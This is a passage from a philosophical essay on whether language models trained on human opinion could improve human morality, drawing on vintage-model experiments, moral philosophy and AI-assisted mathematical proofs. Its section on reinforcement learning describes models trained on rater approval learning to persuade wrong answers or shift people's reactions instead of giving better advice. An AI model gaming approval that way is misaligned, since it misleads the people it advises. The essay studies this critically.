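The surviving text also comes from a narrow group of people. Books from Harvard's library make up almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training data, while London court proceedings, in which servants and labourers speak, make up less than 0.1%. If Anderson is right that reform depends on evidence from people who suffer a wrong, these models lack much of the evidence they would need. A cut-off date also doesn't give a model the outlook of that year. Digital Humanities Now's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) notes that Talkie learned from texts up to 1930, not only from 1930. A model with a cut-off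 of 1913 might seem ahead of its sources on women's suffrage just because it repeats opinions from 1910 rather than 1820.

Sexual harassment would make a better test for such a model than slavery or the punishment of sex between men, because writers had already published good arguments on both by 1913. Researchers could ask the model what is wrong with a foreman dismissing a woman for refusing his advances, and whether the wrong has anything to do with the law of employment. They could then show it twenty accounts like those the women gave in Ithaca, rewritten for a factory of 1913, and ask again. If it connected the cases only after reading the accounts, that would suggest it needed the new evidence. They would also have to ask about eugenics to test whether the model could distinguish a good reform from a bad one.

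## Whether the comparison with human learners holds

The reply that the circularity objection proves too much relies on a comparison with human learners. People learn morality from other people and sometimes improve on what they were taught, so learning from people cannot be what stops a machine from doing the same. But a child does more than take in opinions. She gets hurt, hurts others, sees their faces and hears what they say afterwards. If moral improvement depends on any of this, a model that has only read about it is not in the child's position.

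In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) argues that people and machines could learn morality in much the same way. He compares moral learning with learning to talk. Infants get little instruction in grammar, but they pick it up by predicting what they will hear next. Railton thinks they learn to recognise harm, intention and unfairness with the same general abilities. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures will question an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason, so even small children do not simply copy the adults around them.

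Railton suggests that machines could acquire moral sensitivity by similar means, though he says he has no expertise in building them. An infant predicts the behavior of people who react to her, and the machines he imagines also work alongside people and depend on their cooperation. His account therefore supports the comparison better for a machine that takes part in social life than for one trained on a fixed collection of text.

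Being good at learning also does not guarantee good moral views. A child in a slave society could become very good at predicting who may hit whom and still have bad moral views. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* replies to Railton that philosophers still have to explain why their moral intuitions are trustworthy, even if sophisticated learning produced them.

### Feeling and sympathy

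In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) argues that a being with no feelings cannot understand what it does to others. She imagines creatures that behave exactly like people but feel nothing. If a woman asks one to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, the creature steps back. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. People, by contrast, have an "internal moral lab". When they imagine hurting someone, they remember what pain feels like, and the memory makes them flinch.

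Having felt pain is an input that no text contains, whereas the moral lab makes better use of the text. But Véliz allows that people can sympathise with kinds of pain they have not felt, as someone who has never given birth can with a woman in labour. People can use their own limited experience to understand much of what others describe, but a model would have to start with no experience at all.

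Written accounts may still be enough for judging which acts are wrong. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone knows from her patients that the pain is among the worst. A learner can work out from such accounts how bad a pain is compared with others, how long it lasts and what people would give up to avoid it, and moral verdicts usually depend on facts like these. Railton thinks that a machine could simulate other people's states without "reliving the experience". He compares this with translating the French line "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" A translator does not need to feel nostalgia to see that "the snows of yesteryear" is better than "the snows of previous years".

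Véliz points to psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and can discuss moral arguments but feel no remorse or sympathy. Railton cites research showing that they also have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, so their lack of feeling may not be the only cause of their behaviour. A psychopath who knows that an act is wrong but does it anyway can judge the act correctly but lacks the motivation to follow that judgment.

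Véliz's main conclusion is that algorithms cannot be morally responsible. This leaves open how good their answers could be, since a medical textbook can contain better advice than most doctors give without being responsible for anything.

### Noticing what matters in a particular case

Critics of artificial moral advisers also argue that morality depends on attention to particular situations. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) quote Shannon Vallor's view that acting morally takes "considerable interpretive effort and discerning attention", whichever moral theory a person holds.

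The philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch gave the classic defence of the idea that people can improve their judgement without new evidence. She described a woman who thinks her son has married someone common and childish. The woman then suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, thinks about her daughter-in-law again, and comes to see her as refreshingly simple and youthful. Murdoch adds that the daughter-in-law may have moved abroad or died, so the woman has no new evidence. The woman has made better use of what she already knew, and nothing in the example rules out a learner doing the same with written records.

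In other cases, perception does supply new input. Suppose a nurse asks an old man whether he wants to go home, and he glances at his son before saying yes. If she writes only "patient agrees to discharge", no one reading her notes will know about the glance. A fuller note could mention it, but only if she had noticed it. A model with a camera could also record the glance, though it would still have to recognise that it mattered.

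People also notice things that they cannot put into words. For several years, Railton polled his students at the University of Michigan about runaway trolleys that will kill five workers unless a bystander acts. In one case, the bystander can save the five only by beckoning to a large man, who will step onto the track and stop the trolley with his body. Between 60 and 70% of students said that the bystander should not beckon. In another case, the bystander can wave the five off the track, but a sixth worker will see the gesture, step in the same direction and die. Here 70 to 90% said that the bystander should wave.

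Both gestures lure someone to his death, so the students' reason for treating them differently is not obvious. Railton then asked whether they would still trust a roommate who had done each of these things. Most would have less trust in a roommate who had beckoned, but for most of them, waving would make no difference. He concludes that they were partly judging what kind of person would act that way, and that people may find it hard to recognize when they are doing this. He acknowledges that the polls were informal. If he is right, people's verdicts contain moral knowledge that is missing from their stated reasons, and a model trained on many verdicts could acquire some of it.

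### Living with what one has done

In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), Monash University philosopher Robert Sparrow describes a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. Doctors could probably keep the father alive with a reduced quality of life, or let him die and use his organs to save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night. Sparrow thinks this is a caricature of moral reasoning. He contrasts Adam with Brian, who can sensibly let an app calculate his mortgage payments because it makes no difference who does the sum. Sparrow thinks the decision about the father, however, is Adam's own, as is any remorse that follows.

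Sparrow argues that moral advice gets much of its weight from the life of the person who gives it. In his view, a machine cannot have moral authority because it has no such life and cannot feel remorse. He also denies that any "corpus of ethical truths" exists for a machine to learn from.

The ethicist Nikolaj Møller replies in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* that readers often judge an author wise from a book, without seeing the author's face or hearing their voice. He thinks good judgment matters more than authority. He gives the example of Henry, a shy man with a stutter who speaks without authority, but whose family follow his advice because he judges Christian moral questions superbly. But Møller agrees with Sparrow that experience matters. People do what they think is right, see what happens and sometimes discover they were wrong.

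On Møller's account, living with the consequences of a choice supplies new input, but the lessons can be poor. Adam will never find out what would have happened if he had chosen differently. Remorse can also mislead. A careful driver may feel remorse for the rest of his life after a child runs in front of his car, while many slaveholders apparently felt none.

Written accounts have one advantage over personal experience here. Many families have described such decisions, so a reader can compare those who let a parent die with those who did not. Sparrow himself says that the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar dilemma, and a memoir preserves at least part of that advice. But people who are at peace with their decision may be more willing to write about it, and there are no accounts of kinds of decisions that nobody has faced yet.

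*The Testimony Gap* (2025), which Sparrow wrote with colleagues, extends the argument beyond ethics. It argues that if nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it produces, its output gives us only limited reason to believe anything. Landes and colleagues suggest a way round this problem by distinguishing deference from inspiration. In one of their examples, a biologist's colleague makes his usual joke that she has messed up her statistics, and she thinks back over her draft and realises that she has. She did not have to trust him, because she found the mistake herself. Similarly, someone who works through a model's moral argument for herself does not have to trust the model.

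### Being answered by the people one has wronged

People who have suffered a wrong can complain, demand an apology or refuse an excuse. The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) that morality depends on this. If a man is standing on a woman's foot, she can hope that he will feel sorry for her, but she can also demand that he move, because she has the authority to object. Véliz also holds that a moral agent must be answerable to others.

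Many people anticipate such answers before they act. Railton asked his students to imagine approaching the family of the person they had killed to save the five workers. Most expected to feel regret and guilt if they had waved, with some hope that the family would understand. If they had beckoned, most expected to feel regret and shame, with little or no hope of being understood. But the students were predicting the family's reaction, with no actual family to correct them.

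An actual answer from the person harmed is the clearest case of new input among the four differences. It can reveal a harm that the wrongdoer did not know about or had misunderstood, as women's reports of harassment did in the 1970s. A model can learn from the many such answers preserved in letters, court testimony and complaints. But a written complaint contains no reply to a new excuse, and people with little power often leave no record.

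### What models receive besides opinions

Developers train language models by reinforcement learning as well as by having them imitate people. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Software can often score programs and mathematical proofs, so nobody needs to know the right answer beforehand.

A common version of this training also penalises the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. The best compromise is

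p′(*y*) ∝ p(*y*) × e^(r(*y*)/β),

where p(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* before training, r(*y*) is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that β is 0.2 and each answer earns a reward of either 1 or 0.

| Answer | Before training | After training with a checker that rewards only the right answer | After training with raters who also reward the persuasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
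| Right | 1% | 60% | 9% |
| Wrong but persuasive | 9% | 4% | 85% |
| Wrong and unpersuasive | 90% | 36% | 6% |

Sharpening would have removed the right answer because it was the rarest. Training with the checker makes it the most common. Training with raters who cannot tell it from the persuasive answer also makes it somewhat more common, but mostly teaches the model to persuade them. Neither kind of training can help if the model never produces the right answer.

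Models can also use tools. A calculator only processes information the model already has, but a search engine can find facts that people recorded after the model was trained, and a laboratory instrument can supply observations that nobody has recorded.

Conversations are another source, because users describe circumstances that no book contains and some come back to report how the advice turned out. Railton expects machines to learn about people's needs by keeping elderly people company or helping students. But a chatbot retains little from a conversation unless the system stores it or the developer trains on it. It also usually gets only one person's account. If a man asks whether he treated his sister fairly, he can answer further questions, but the chatbot can't check his answers with her.

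In *Possibilities and challenges in the moral growth of large language models*, Wang, Wang and Cao (2024) count human feedback as a kind of experience. They apply the philosopher John Dewey's theory that moral development proceeds from impulse to habit to character. They found that OpenAI's GPT models had become much more competent at moral tasks but had not reached character, possibly because they lack self-consciousness. Ratings do give a model information about how people react to answers that nobody had written before. But raters generally judge the wording of advice and do not have to experience its results.

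### What a checker made possible in mathematics

Mathematics shows what a learner can do when software can recognise a right answer. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presented 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, proving one conjecture and finding a counterexample to another. Four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

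By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI published many of these solutions that month, among over 700 proofs by an unreleased model.

An even more famous result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs and found every step valid. Mathematicians are also examining a rival proof written without AI. Because Alpöge chose the approach he and Claude took, Astra's solutions are better evidence of what a model can do without a human partner.

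These proofs are in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of an argument, so nobody has to trust the model (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A model can therefore make thousands of bad attempts without misleading anyone, and only one has to pass. Developers can also use the verified proofs to train later models, according to *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* in the Czech business newspaper e15.

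A claim made without such a check can be much less impressive than it sounds. SiliconANGLE reports that in October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, said GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. The model had actually found solutions that mathematicians had already published. This was a useful selection from its sources, but it did not go beyond them. Astra's results are less likely to be explained by such retrieval, since Bloom knew of no solution to any of the 68 problems and the model had no internet access while it worked.

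Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement at the top of the file, which may not be the question people meant to ask. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) stresses that somebody must confirm that this statement is the real problem. The Lean community has done so for the Riemann hypothesis, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Earlier, in September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem.

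The Erdős results show that a machine can reach right answers that none of its sources contained, but not that it can go beyond the closure of its data, because the proofs follow from axioms that mathematicians already accept. Lean only checks whether they do. Quanta Magazine reports that an earlier AI solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to that problem before, which is an example of large-scale composition.

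### What could check a moral answer?

An imperfect moral checker could still be useful. In the earlier example, 1,000 people each defended an unpopular moral view and 20 of them were right. Suppose a check passes all 20 right views and one in ten of the wrong ones, leaving 118 views, 98 of them wrong. A second check of the same quality leaves about 30, of which two-thirds are right, and a third leaves about 21, of which 95% are right. But this works only if the checks make their mistakes independently, because three checks that have the same bias would be little better than one.

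Consistency is the easiest check to automate, but it misses most mistakes. The three yes/no questions in the fishing example have eight possible sets of answers, and only one set is inconsistent: hurting an animal for fun is wrong, the hook hurts the fish, and fishing for fun is fine. A consistency check passes the right set and six wrong ones. It also supplies no new input, so it can only help a learner make better use of what it already has.

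The considered reactions of those affected would supply new input. Reactions are considered when people know the facts, have had time to think and are not afraid to speak. In Railton's classes, some reactions survived reflection better than others. When he first asked about programming a self-driving car to crash into a wall and kill its passenger to save five pedestrians, 35% of students approved. Over the years, this rose to 65%. Discussion during the term also removed the difference between answers to this question and to one in which a bystander dies instead of the passenger. It had much less effect on answers about beckoning and waving. A poll cannot show whether the students who changed their minds had learned something or had merely found their lecturer persuasive.

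Many of those affected, such as animals and people not yet born, cannot take part, and someone who has grown up with an injustice may say that she does not mind it. Those who benefit from a practice are affected by its abolition too, so somebody has to decide how much their complaints should count. A model trained to win approval could also learn to change people's reactions instead of improving its advice.

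Social experiments can test the predictions behind a moral view, as emancipation tested the claim that freed people would not work. In 1959, the English judge Patrick Devlin argued that a society might disintegrate if the law stopped enforcing its shared morality. Parliament legalised most private sex between men in England and Wales in 1967, and social order did not break down, which is evidence against Devlin if that is what he meant by disintegration. If he meant that shared morality would change, it did change, and people still had to decide whether that was a loss. The experiment also could not refute someone who thought such acts wrong whatever their effects. Experiments like this take decades and can badly harm people when the new policy is a mistake.

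None of these checks is nearly as reliable as the proof checker Lean. The difficult part of proving a theorem is finding the proof, which software can then verify. In ethics, people may already have found the right answer and still be unable to tell that it is right.

### A missing ability or missing inputs?

A narrower version of the objection survives because people and models differ. Vallor's mirror metaphor fits a model that learns from a fixed collection of opinions and gets no feedback from the people its advice affects. Such a model lacks some of the evidence that has corrected people's moral views. Children get this evidence as well as their parents' opinions, so pointing out that they learn from their parents does not adequately answer the objection.

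A critic can add that a model would not get the same benefit from receiving these inputs separately. When a woman hurts her brother, she sees his face, feels ashamed and has to go on living with him. Her shame makes her listen to his side, and what he says changes how she sees the next quarrel. A model might receive a transcript of everything he said but have no reason to care about it.

But people also learn about most wrongs from others' accounts. Nobody has been a slave, a refugee, a wheelchair user and a dying patient, and many men came to understand sexual harassment because women told them about it. If testimony could never substitute for experience, most people could know very little about most injustices. Véliz could answer that these listeners had at least felt some pain and humiliation, which helped them understand what they heard. Researchers could test how much such feelings matter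 by asking models and people to predict how those affected by a new practice would react to it after reflection. If models did as well as people who had lived through something similar, their lack of feeling would not have made them less accurate.

On this view, the differences show which inputs a model would need. Developers could supply some of them by letting the model follow up on its advice, hear from people other than the user and learn from the results. This leaves open whether a model that felt nothing could ever value what it learned, but an assistant may not need to, because its user can. For example, a woman who has quarrelled with her sister can ask a model what she might have overlooked, then ask her sister. If she instead accepts the model's guess about what her sister would say, she misses evidence that could have corrected both her and the model. Landes and colleagues warn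 that she may also lose the skill of judging for herself, much as people who always rely on GPS lose their sense of direction.

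## Which version the circularity objection needs

Critics who deny that AI could "improve human morality" may be denying any of three things. An AI might spread a better view that some people already hold, so that common practice catches up. It might reach a better view that nobody holds yet. Or it might reach one that people could never reach by reflecting on present opinion, because the evidence for it is missing from the record. Each version of the claim that a learner cannot exceed its training data rules out a different set of these possibilities.

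### The objection with each version as its premise

Every reconstruction starts from the premise that a language model takes its moral judgments from recorded human opinion, adds one version of the limit, and concludes that the model cannot improve human morality. The argument may be invalid, or it may be valid but have a false premise.

With the average version, the conclusion follows for all three aims, provided the limit applies to each question separately. If it applied only to the overall score, a model could be right about slavery and offset that with errors on other questions. On a question that 10% of the sources get right, the model would be right at most 10% of the time, so it could not persuade everyone else of the minority's view. It could still help some individuals. In the earlier example of A, B and C, B answered 37.5% of the questions correctly and the sources averaged 46%,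 so a model that only matched the average would on average give B better answers than her own.

This argument is valid, but its premise is false. Models, children and moral reformers have all done better than the average of their sources.

Even if the best-opinion version limits a model's answer to each question, the model can still spread a minority view. In 1700, such a model could have told every slaveholder what the Germantown signers had written in 1688. But the objection's conclusion does follow for views that nobody holds yet.

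It would not follow if "best" meant the single source who is right most often. A learner could work out the right answer to question 7, which A, B and C all got wrong, and get only three other questions right. It would score 50%, no better than A or C, but it would have reached a view that none of them held.

The best-opinion version is also false as a general claim about learners. Abreu and colleagues' model answered some questions that none of its sources could have answered, and GPT-6 Astra proved results that no mathematician was known to have proved. Nobody has shown a language model giving a moral answer better than every answer in its data, so a critic could limit the claim to language models and morality. But she would need a reason to think that composition works in other subjects and fails in ethics. The lack of a demonstration is a weak reason, because researchers have no agreed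 way to check whether a new moral answer is better.

With the closure version, the conclusion follows only for views that no reflection on present opinion could produce, and for those views it does little more than restate the premise.

| What the AI would have to do | Average version | Best-opinion version (best answer to each question) | Closure version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread a better view that some people already hold | Ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
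| Reach a better view that nobody holds yet | Ruled out | Ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Reach a better view that no reflection on present opinion could yield | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Is the version true? | No | No, though no model has been shown to pass this limit in ethics | Nearly by definition for a learner with no new input, but not for one that receives it |

Suppose that most people today make ten serious moral errors. On four of them, a minority already has the right view. On another three, nobody does, but people would reach it through reflection. Only new evidence would reveal the last three. If the average version were true, a model could not help people correct any of the ten errors. It could help with four if the best-opinion version were true, and with seven if the closure version were true.

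A premise of the original argument was that an AI must offer better moral judgments "than people already have". The objection needs the average version if this means better than most people have, but the best-opinion version is enough if it means better than anyone has. The closure version is too weak in either case.

### How the argument shifts between versions

The closure version is the easiest to defend because it rules out so little. Suppose people accept 1,000 moral and factual claims. These form nearly half a million pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The conclusion about fishing for fun followed from just one pair. Nobody has worked through all the combinations, and some may well commit people to conclusions that would surprise them.

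A critic can make the objection look stronger than it is by defending the closure version and then drawing a conclusion that needs the average version. Suppose someone in 1687 had argued that a learner with only Pennsylvanian opinion to go on could never get beyond what reflection on that opinion would reach. That sounds right, but it doesn't follow that the learner must accept slavery because its neighbours did. A year later, four Quakers showed that slavery broke rules their neighbours already professed.

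Vallor makes something like this shift in her interview with New Humanist. She says that models only mirror "statistically common patterns", which is close to the average version. Her claim that they can reflect only the past is closer to the closure version. She concludes that relying on AI to plan the future will keep people on "the very same paths" and that only human moral imagination can find new ones.

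The claim about the past is much easier to accept than the claim about common patterns, but it does not support this conclusion, because the past contains much besides its most common patterns. Vallor herself describes history as full of resistance and reinvention, and the training data include records of both. A model that drew on those records could recommend a path that few people have ever taken.

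An interview leaves little room for formal argument, and Vallor could reply that a record of past reinvention does not give a model the capacity to reinvent anything. That may be true, but the claim that models lack this capacity needs its own evidence, and the fact that all their data come from the past does not provide it.

Kenward and Sinclair avoid the shift, because their worry about "calcified" values depends on what companies will choose to build. They also admit that in 2021 too few machines were making moral decisions for anyone to judge how large the risk was.

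### Repairing the objection

A critic could accept that the closure version leaves most improvements possible and argue that it rules out the ones that matter most. Her argument would be:

1. Nearly all of a model's sources share the worst moral errors of the present.
2. Only new input can correct these errors.
3. People receive such input, and language models do not.
4. So people can correct the worst moral errors of the present, but a language model trained on their opinions cannot.

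The objection needs the word "only" in premise 2, because if people could correct these errors either through experience or by thinking harder, a model might correct them by reasoning alone.

Premise 1 is difficult to test because any error a critic can name already has at least one opponent. Many people think the treatment of farm animals is a serious wrong, for example, so their view is in the data and a model could select it. The premise has to concern errors that hardly anyone has noticed, and the evidence for those can come only from history. Historians could list the moral changes that most people now regard as improvements and count how many had defenders in print fifty years before the majority accepted them. The abolition of slavery had many such defenders. The more changes that had none, the more likely it is that people today share errors nobody has written about.

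Models trained on old text provide a little evidence about shared errors. *Wieszcz-XIX* prompted two of its Polish models with a phrase from the period, "The Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller model produced a hostile stereotype of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic study and invented contradictory population figures. Given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a classical Chinese model with a cut-off of 1840, warns that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

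These examples show that models absorb the prejudices in their data, but not that nearly everyone shared those prejudices. The Jews of Galicia presumably did not see themselves as that newspaper column described them. The Polish prompt named the topic, which made the model more likely to produce the kind of text in which the prejudice was common.

Premise 2 is false for some of the worst past errors. Of the three reforms described earlier, only the campaign against sexual harassment clearly needed evidence that nobody had recorded. *Bounded Morality* gives a more general reason to doubt the premise. It treats human morality as the product of minds with limited time and mental resources, so a system that copies human judgments directly may copy those limits too. It therefore recommends reproducing how moral ability grows with resources instead of the judgments themselves. If a moral error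 comes from too little thought, more thought might correct it without new evidence.

Direct evidence could come from checking whether models trained on old text anticipate later moral reforms. *Introducing talkie*, the announcement of the 1930 model, proposes a similar test for later inventions and discoveries, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. If a model reached a later moral view by reasoning, without new testimony, premise 2 would be false of the error the model had corrected.

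If the model failed, the result would be harder to interpret. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cut-off date. A failure might therefore reflect a weak model rather than missing evidence. Yakura and colleagues add that talking to such a model does not establish what people of the period believed, which also limits its use as evidence for premise 1.

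Whether premise 3 is true depends on the system. It holds for a model that learns only from a fixed collection of text, but less well for a chatbot that also receives search results and reports from users. A critic would have to find out what information each system receives, especially whether it ever includes information from the people affected by the system's advice. Developers can change what a system receives, so the premise could be true of one model and false of its successor.

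The repaired argument does not count against human education, because children who learn their parents' errors also meet people whom those errors harm, and so can correct them. It does not count against reform either, and even suggests why reformers have often done well to listen to those who suffer a wrong. But it does imply that someone who only reads could never correct the worst errors of her time. Bentham came close to doing so, which is another reason to doubt premise 2.

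Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than the original objection. Farley's students had the experience that recorded opinion lacked, but a model could have helped them compare twenty accounts, notice what the accounts had in common and find the law that applied. The repaired argument shows at most that a model could not have done this work without them.

### Whether people could recognise a better view

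The circularity objection is often confused with another argument, that people might be unable to tell a model that had surpassed them morally from one that had gone wrong. They would have to judge the model's moral view by the standards they hold now, and if that view corrected an error in those standards, the correction would look to them like a mistake.

Suppose most people are right about 80 of 100 yes/no moral questions. A model that is right about all 100 will agree with them on 80. A second model that shares all 20 of their errors and makes 20 more will also agree with them on 80, 60 that both get right and 20 that both get wrong. People who score the models by agreement will give both 80%, although the first is always right and the second is right only 60% of the time. A model that copied the majority would score 100% and look better than either.

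This argument does not depend on any limit on what the learner can do, so it applies equally to a perfect model or to a visitor from a wiser society who had never read any human opinions. The circularity objection also has a different conclusion, that a model could not have better moral views than people do. The conclusion here is that a model might have better views, but people would not have good reason to accept them.

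An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows how much depends on who is judging. People tend to believe that earlier generations were more moral than their own, although surveys over several decades suggest little change. In the experiment, 240 people talked either to Talkie, the 1930 model, or to GPT-5.5, then tried to predict whether their model would call various contested situations good, bad or neither, and what reasons it would give. Those who had talked to Talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral.

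The participants judged the answers of a model from 1930 by the standards of 2026. A reader in 1930 who saw GPT-5.5's answers might have concluded that morality was about to collapse. Each would have found the other period's views worse, and the experiment gives no way to decide which period's views are better.

### Epistemic circularity

Philosophers have studied the same difficulty in a more basic form. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), William Alston asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. Someone could collect a large sample of beliefs based on perception, such as that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and check how many are true. But she would have to check them by looking, and even if she set up a camera, somebody would have to look at the photographs. So even if 97% of the beliefs turned out to be true, she would have relied on perception to conclude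 that perception is reliable.

Alston calls her argument epistemically circular, because she can accept its premises only if she already trusts perception in practice. It is not circular in the ordinary way, because its conclusion is not among its premises.

Moral judgment seems to be in the same position. To show that people's moral judgments are mostly right, someone would have to know which ones are right, and she could find that out only by making moral judgments.

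Alston argues that an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion, as long as people can be justified in believing what they see before they have shown that their eyes are reliable. He thinks they can. If people had to justify every source before using it, each justification would need another, and nobody could begin. But he accepts that such an argument cannot rationally convince someone who truly doubts perception, because she would also doubt the premises.

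The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes a difficulty that Alston himself raised in 1993. A believer in crystal balls can use the same defence, since if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its record can show that it is. The defence therefore does not help anyone decide which sources to trust.

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated the problem in 2000 with Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's fuel gauge reads without knowing whether it works. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. The gauge does work, so each of her beliefs about the tank comes from a reliable source, but she has not tested it. Vogel calls this bootstrapping. A person would be doing the same if she asked a chatbot a hundred moral questions, believed every answer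 and concluded that it had been right a hundred times. A slaveholder would also be doing it if he reviewed his own moral judgments and found that he agreed with all of them.

One way to rule out bootstrapping is to require that people know a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. Stewart Cohen, who calls the results of bootstrapping "easy knowledge", discusses a requirement of this kind. But people usually find out whether a source is reliable by checking some of its claims. If they must check every source before using it, and can check it only with another source, they can never start. Ancient sceptics knew this as the problem of the criterion, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no completely satisfactory solution exists.

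The circularity problem applies to people as well as AI. If circularity were enough to stop people from recognising a better moral view, it would also undermine their confidence in their current views and in their eyesight. A critic who rejects a model's view because it conflicts with her own is relying on her own moral judgment, which she cannot check independently either.

The problem is more serious when people already have a reason to doubt the source. If Roxanne's mechanic tells her that the gauge is broken, looking at it again will not settle the matter. The history of slavery gives people a similar reason to doubt majority opinion, and they cannot remove the doubt by asking the majority again. But moral opinion includes principles, reactions to particular cases and beliefs about what helps or harms people, and one of these can reveal a fault in another. People can also see what happens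 after they take advice. A man who makes peace with his brother on a model's suggestion does not need a theory of ethics to notice that they are both happier.

### Following a reformer's reasons

People have come to see that some moral reformers were right, which they could not have done if a better view always looked like a mistake. A Quaker who read the Germantown protest could accept its argument without knowing whether its signers were good judges of morality. He only had to agree that buying stolen goods is wrong and that traders had stolen the people they sold. He still relied on his own moral judgment, but on a part of it that neither side disputed.

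Kenward and Sinclair face a related challenge. If they can recognise moral progress, it seems engineers could identify the right values and build them into machines. They reply that their Minimal Principle identifies some improvements but not a complete set of values. People can likewise see that one view is better than another without knowing what the best view is.

The reply from reformers has weaknesses. A listener who sees that two of his beliefs conflict can give up the wrong one, as Fitzhugh did when he rejected equality. Later generations may also have accepted a reform for reasons that had little to do with the argument. Kenward and Sinclair point out that successful movements have used personal example and self-sacrifice as well as reasons. They think machines could only give reasons, which they regard as among the least effective methods of persuasion.

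Experiments since then suggest that machines can persuade people about moral questions, but not that people are persuaded by the reasons given. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell an old laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to an online buyer for $300. In their first experiment, participants trusted a human adviser more than an AI but changed their answers just as much in response to either.

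In the third experiment, 663 people in Britain read advice from a language model that always favoured the selfish choice. Some read good reasons for it, some read only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma, and some read absurd reasons, such as that the laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated.

| What the advice contained | Effect on participants' answers |
|---|---|
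| Recommendation with good reasons | More selfish |
| Recommendation with no reasons | More selfish, with no significant difference from good reasons |
| Recommendation with absurd reasons | Less selfish |

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a model's advice as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong. Participants rated the model most trustworthy when its reasons were good and least trustworthy when they were absurd, but good reasons did not sway them significantly more than a recommendation without reasons.

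This counts against the idea that people usually accept better moral advice because they have followed the argument. It is weaker evidence about moral reform. Most people can think of a reason to take an extra $100 on their own, so leaving the reason out may not have made the advice much less persuasive. A reformer's argument is more likely to be new to listeners, who may have years to think it over. The second experiment is more discouraging for reformers who ask people to make sacrifices, because participants trusted the model more when it recommended the altruistic choice, but its selfish advice changed their answers more.

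A lasting change of mind also doesn't show that someone has recognised a better view. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), people rated how immoral an event was on a nine-point scale and then discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot's instructions were to push ratings below five up and ratings above five down, without telling the person the direction. Someone who began at three and someone who began at seven would therefore have heard opposite arguments about the same event. Nothing in the procedure required the new rating to be better than the old one.

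To test for recognition, researchers could have equally persuasive chatbots argue both sides of a question to every participant. Months later, they could check which view people held and whether they could explain why. If people more often held the better-supported view, and could give the argument for it, that would be evidence that they had followed the reasons. The researchers would need questions where they could tell in advance which side had better support, perhaps because the other side depended on a factual mistake.

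The recognition argument is therefore strongest against a model that gives verdicts without reasons people can follow. If a model's view lies within the reflective closure of people's opinions, there is an argument for it that starts from things they already believe. They could check that argument without first deciding whether to trust the model. But it might be too long for anyone to follow, and ethics has no proof checker like Lean to verify the steps for them.
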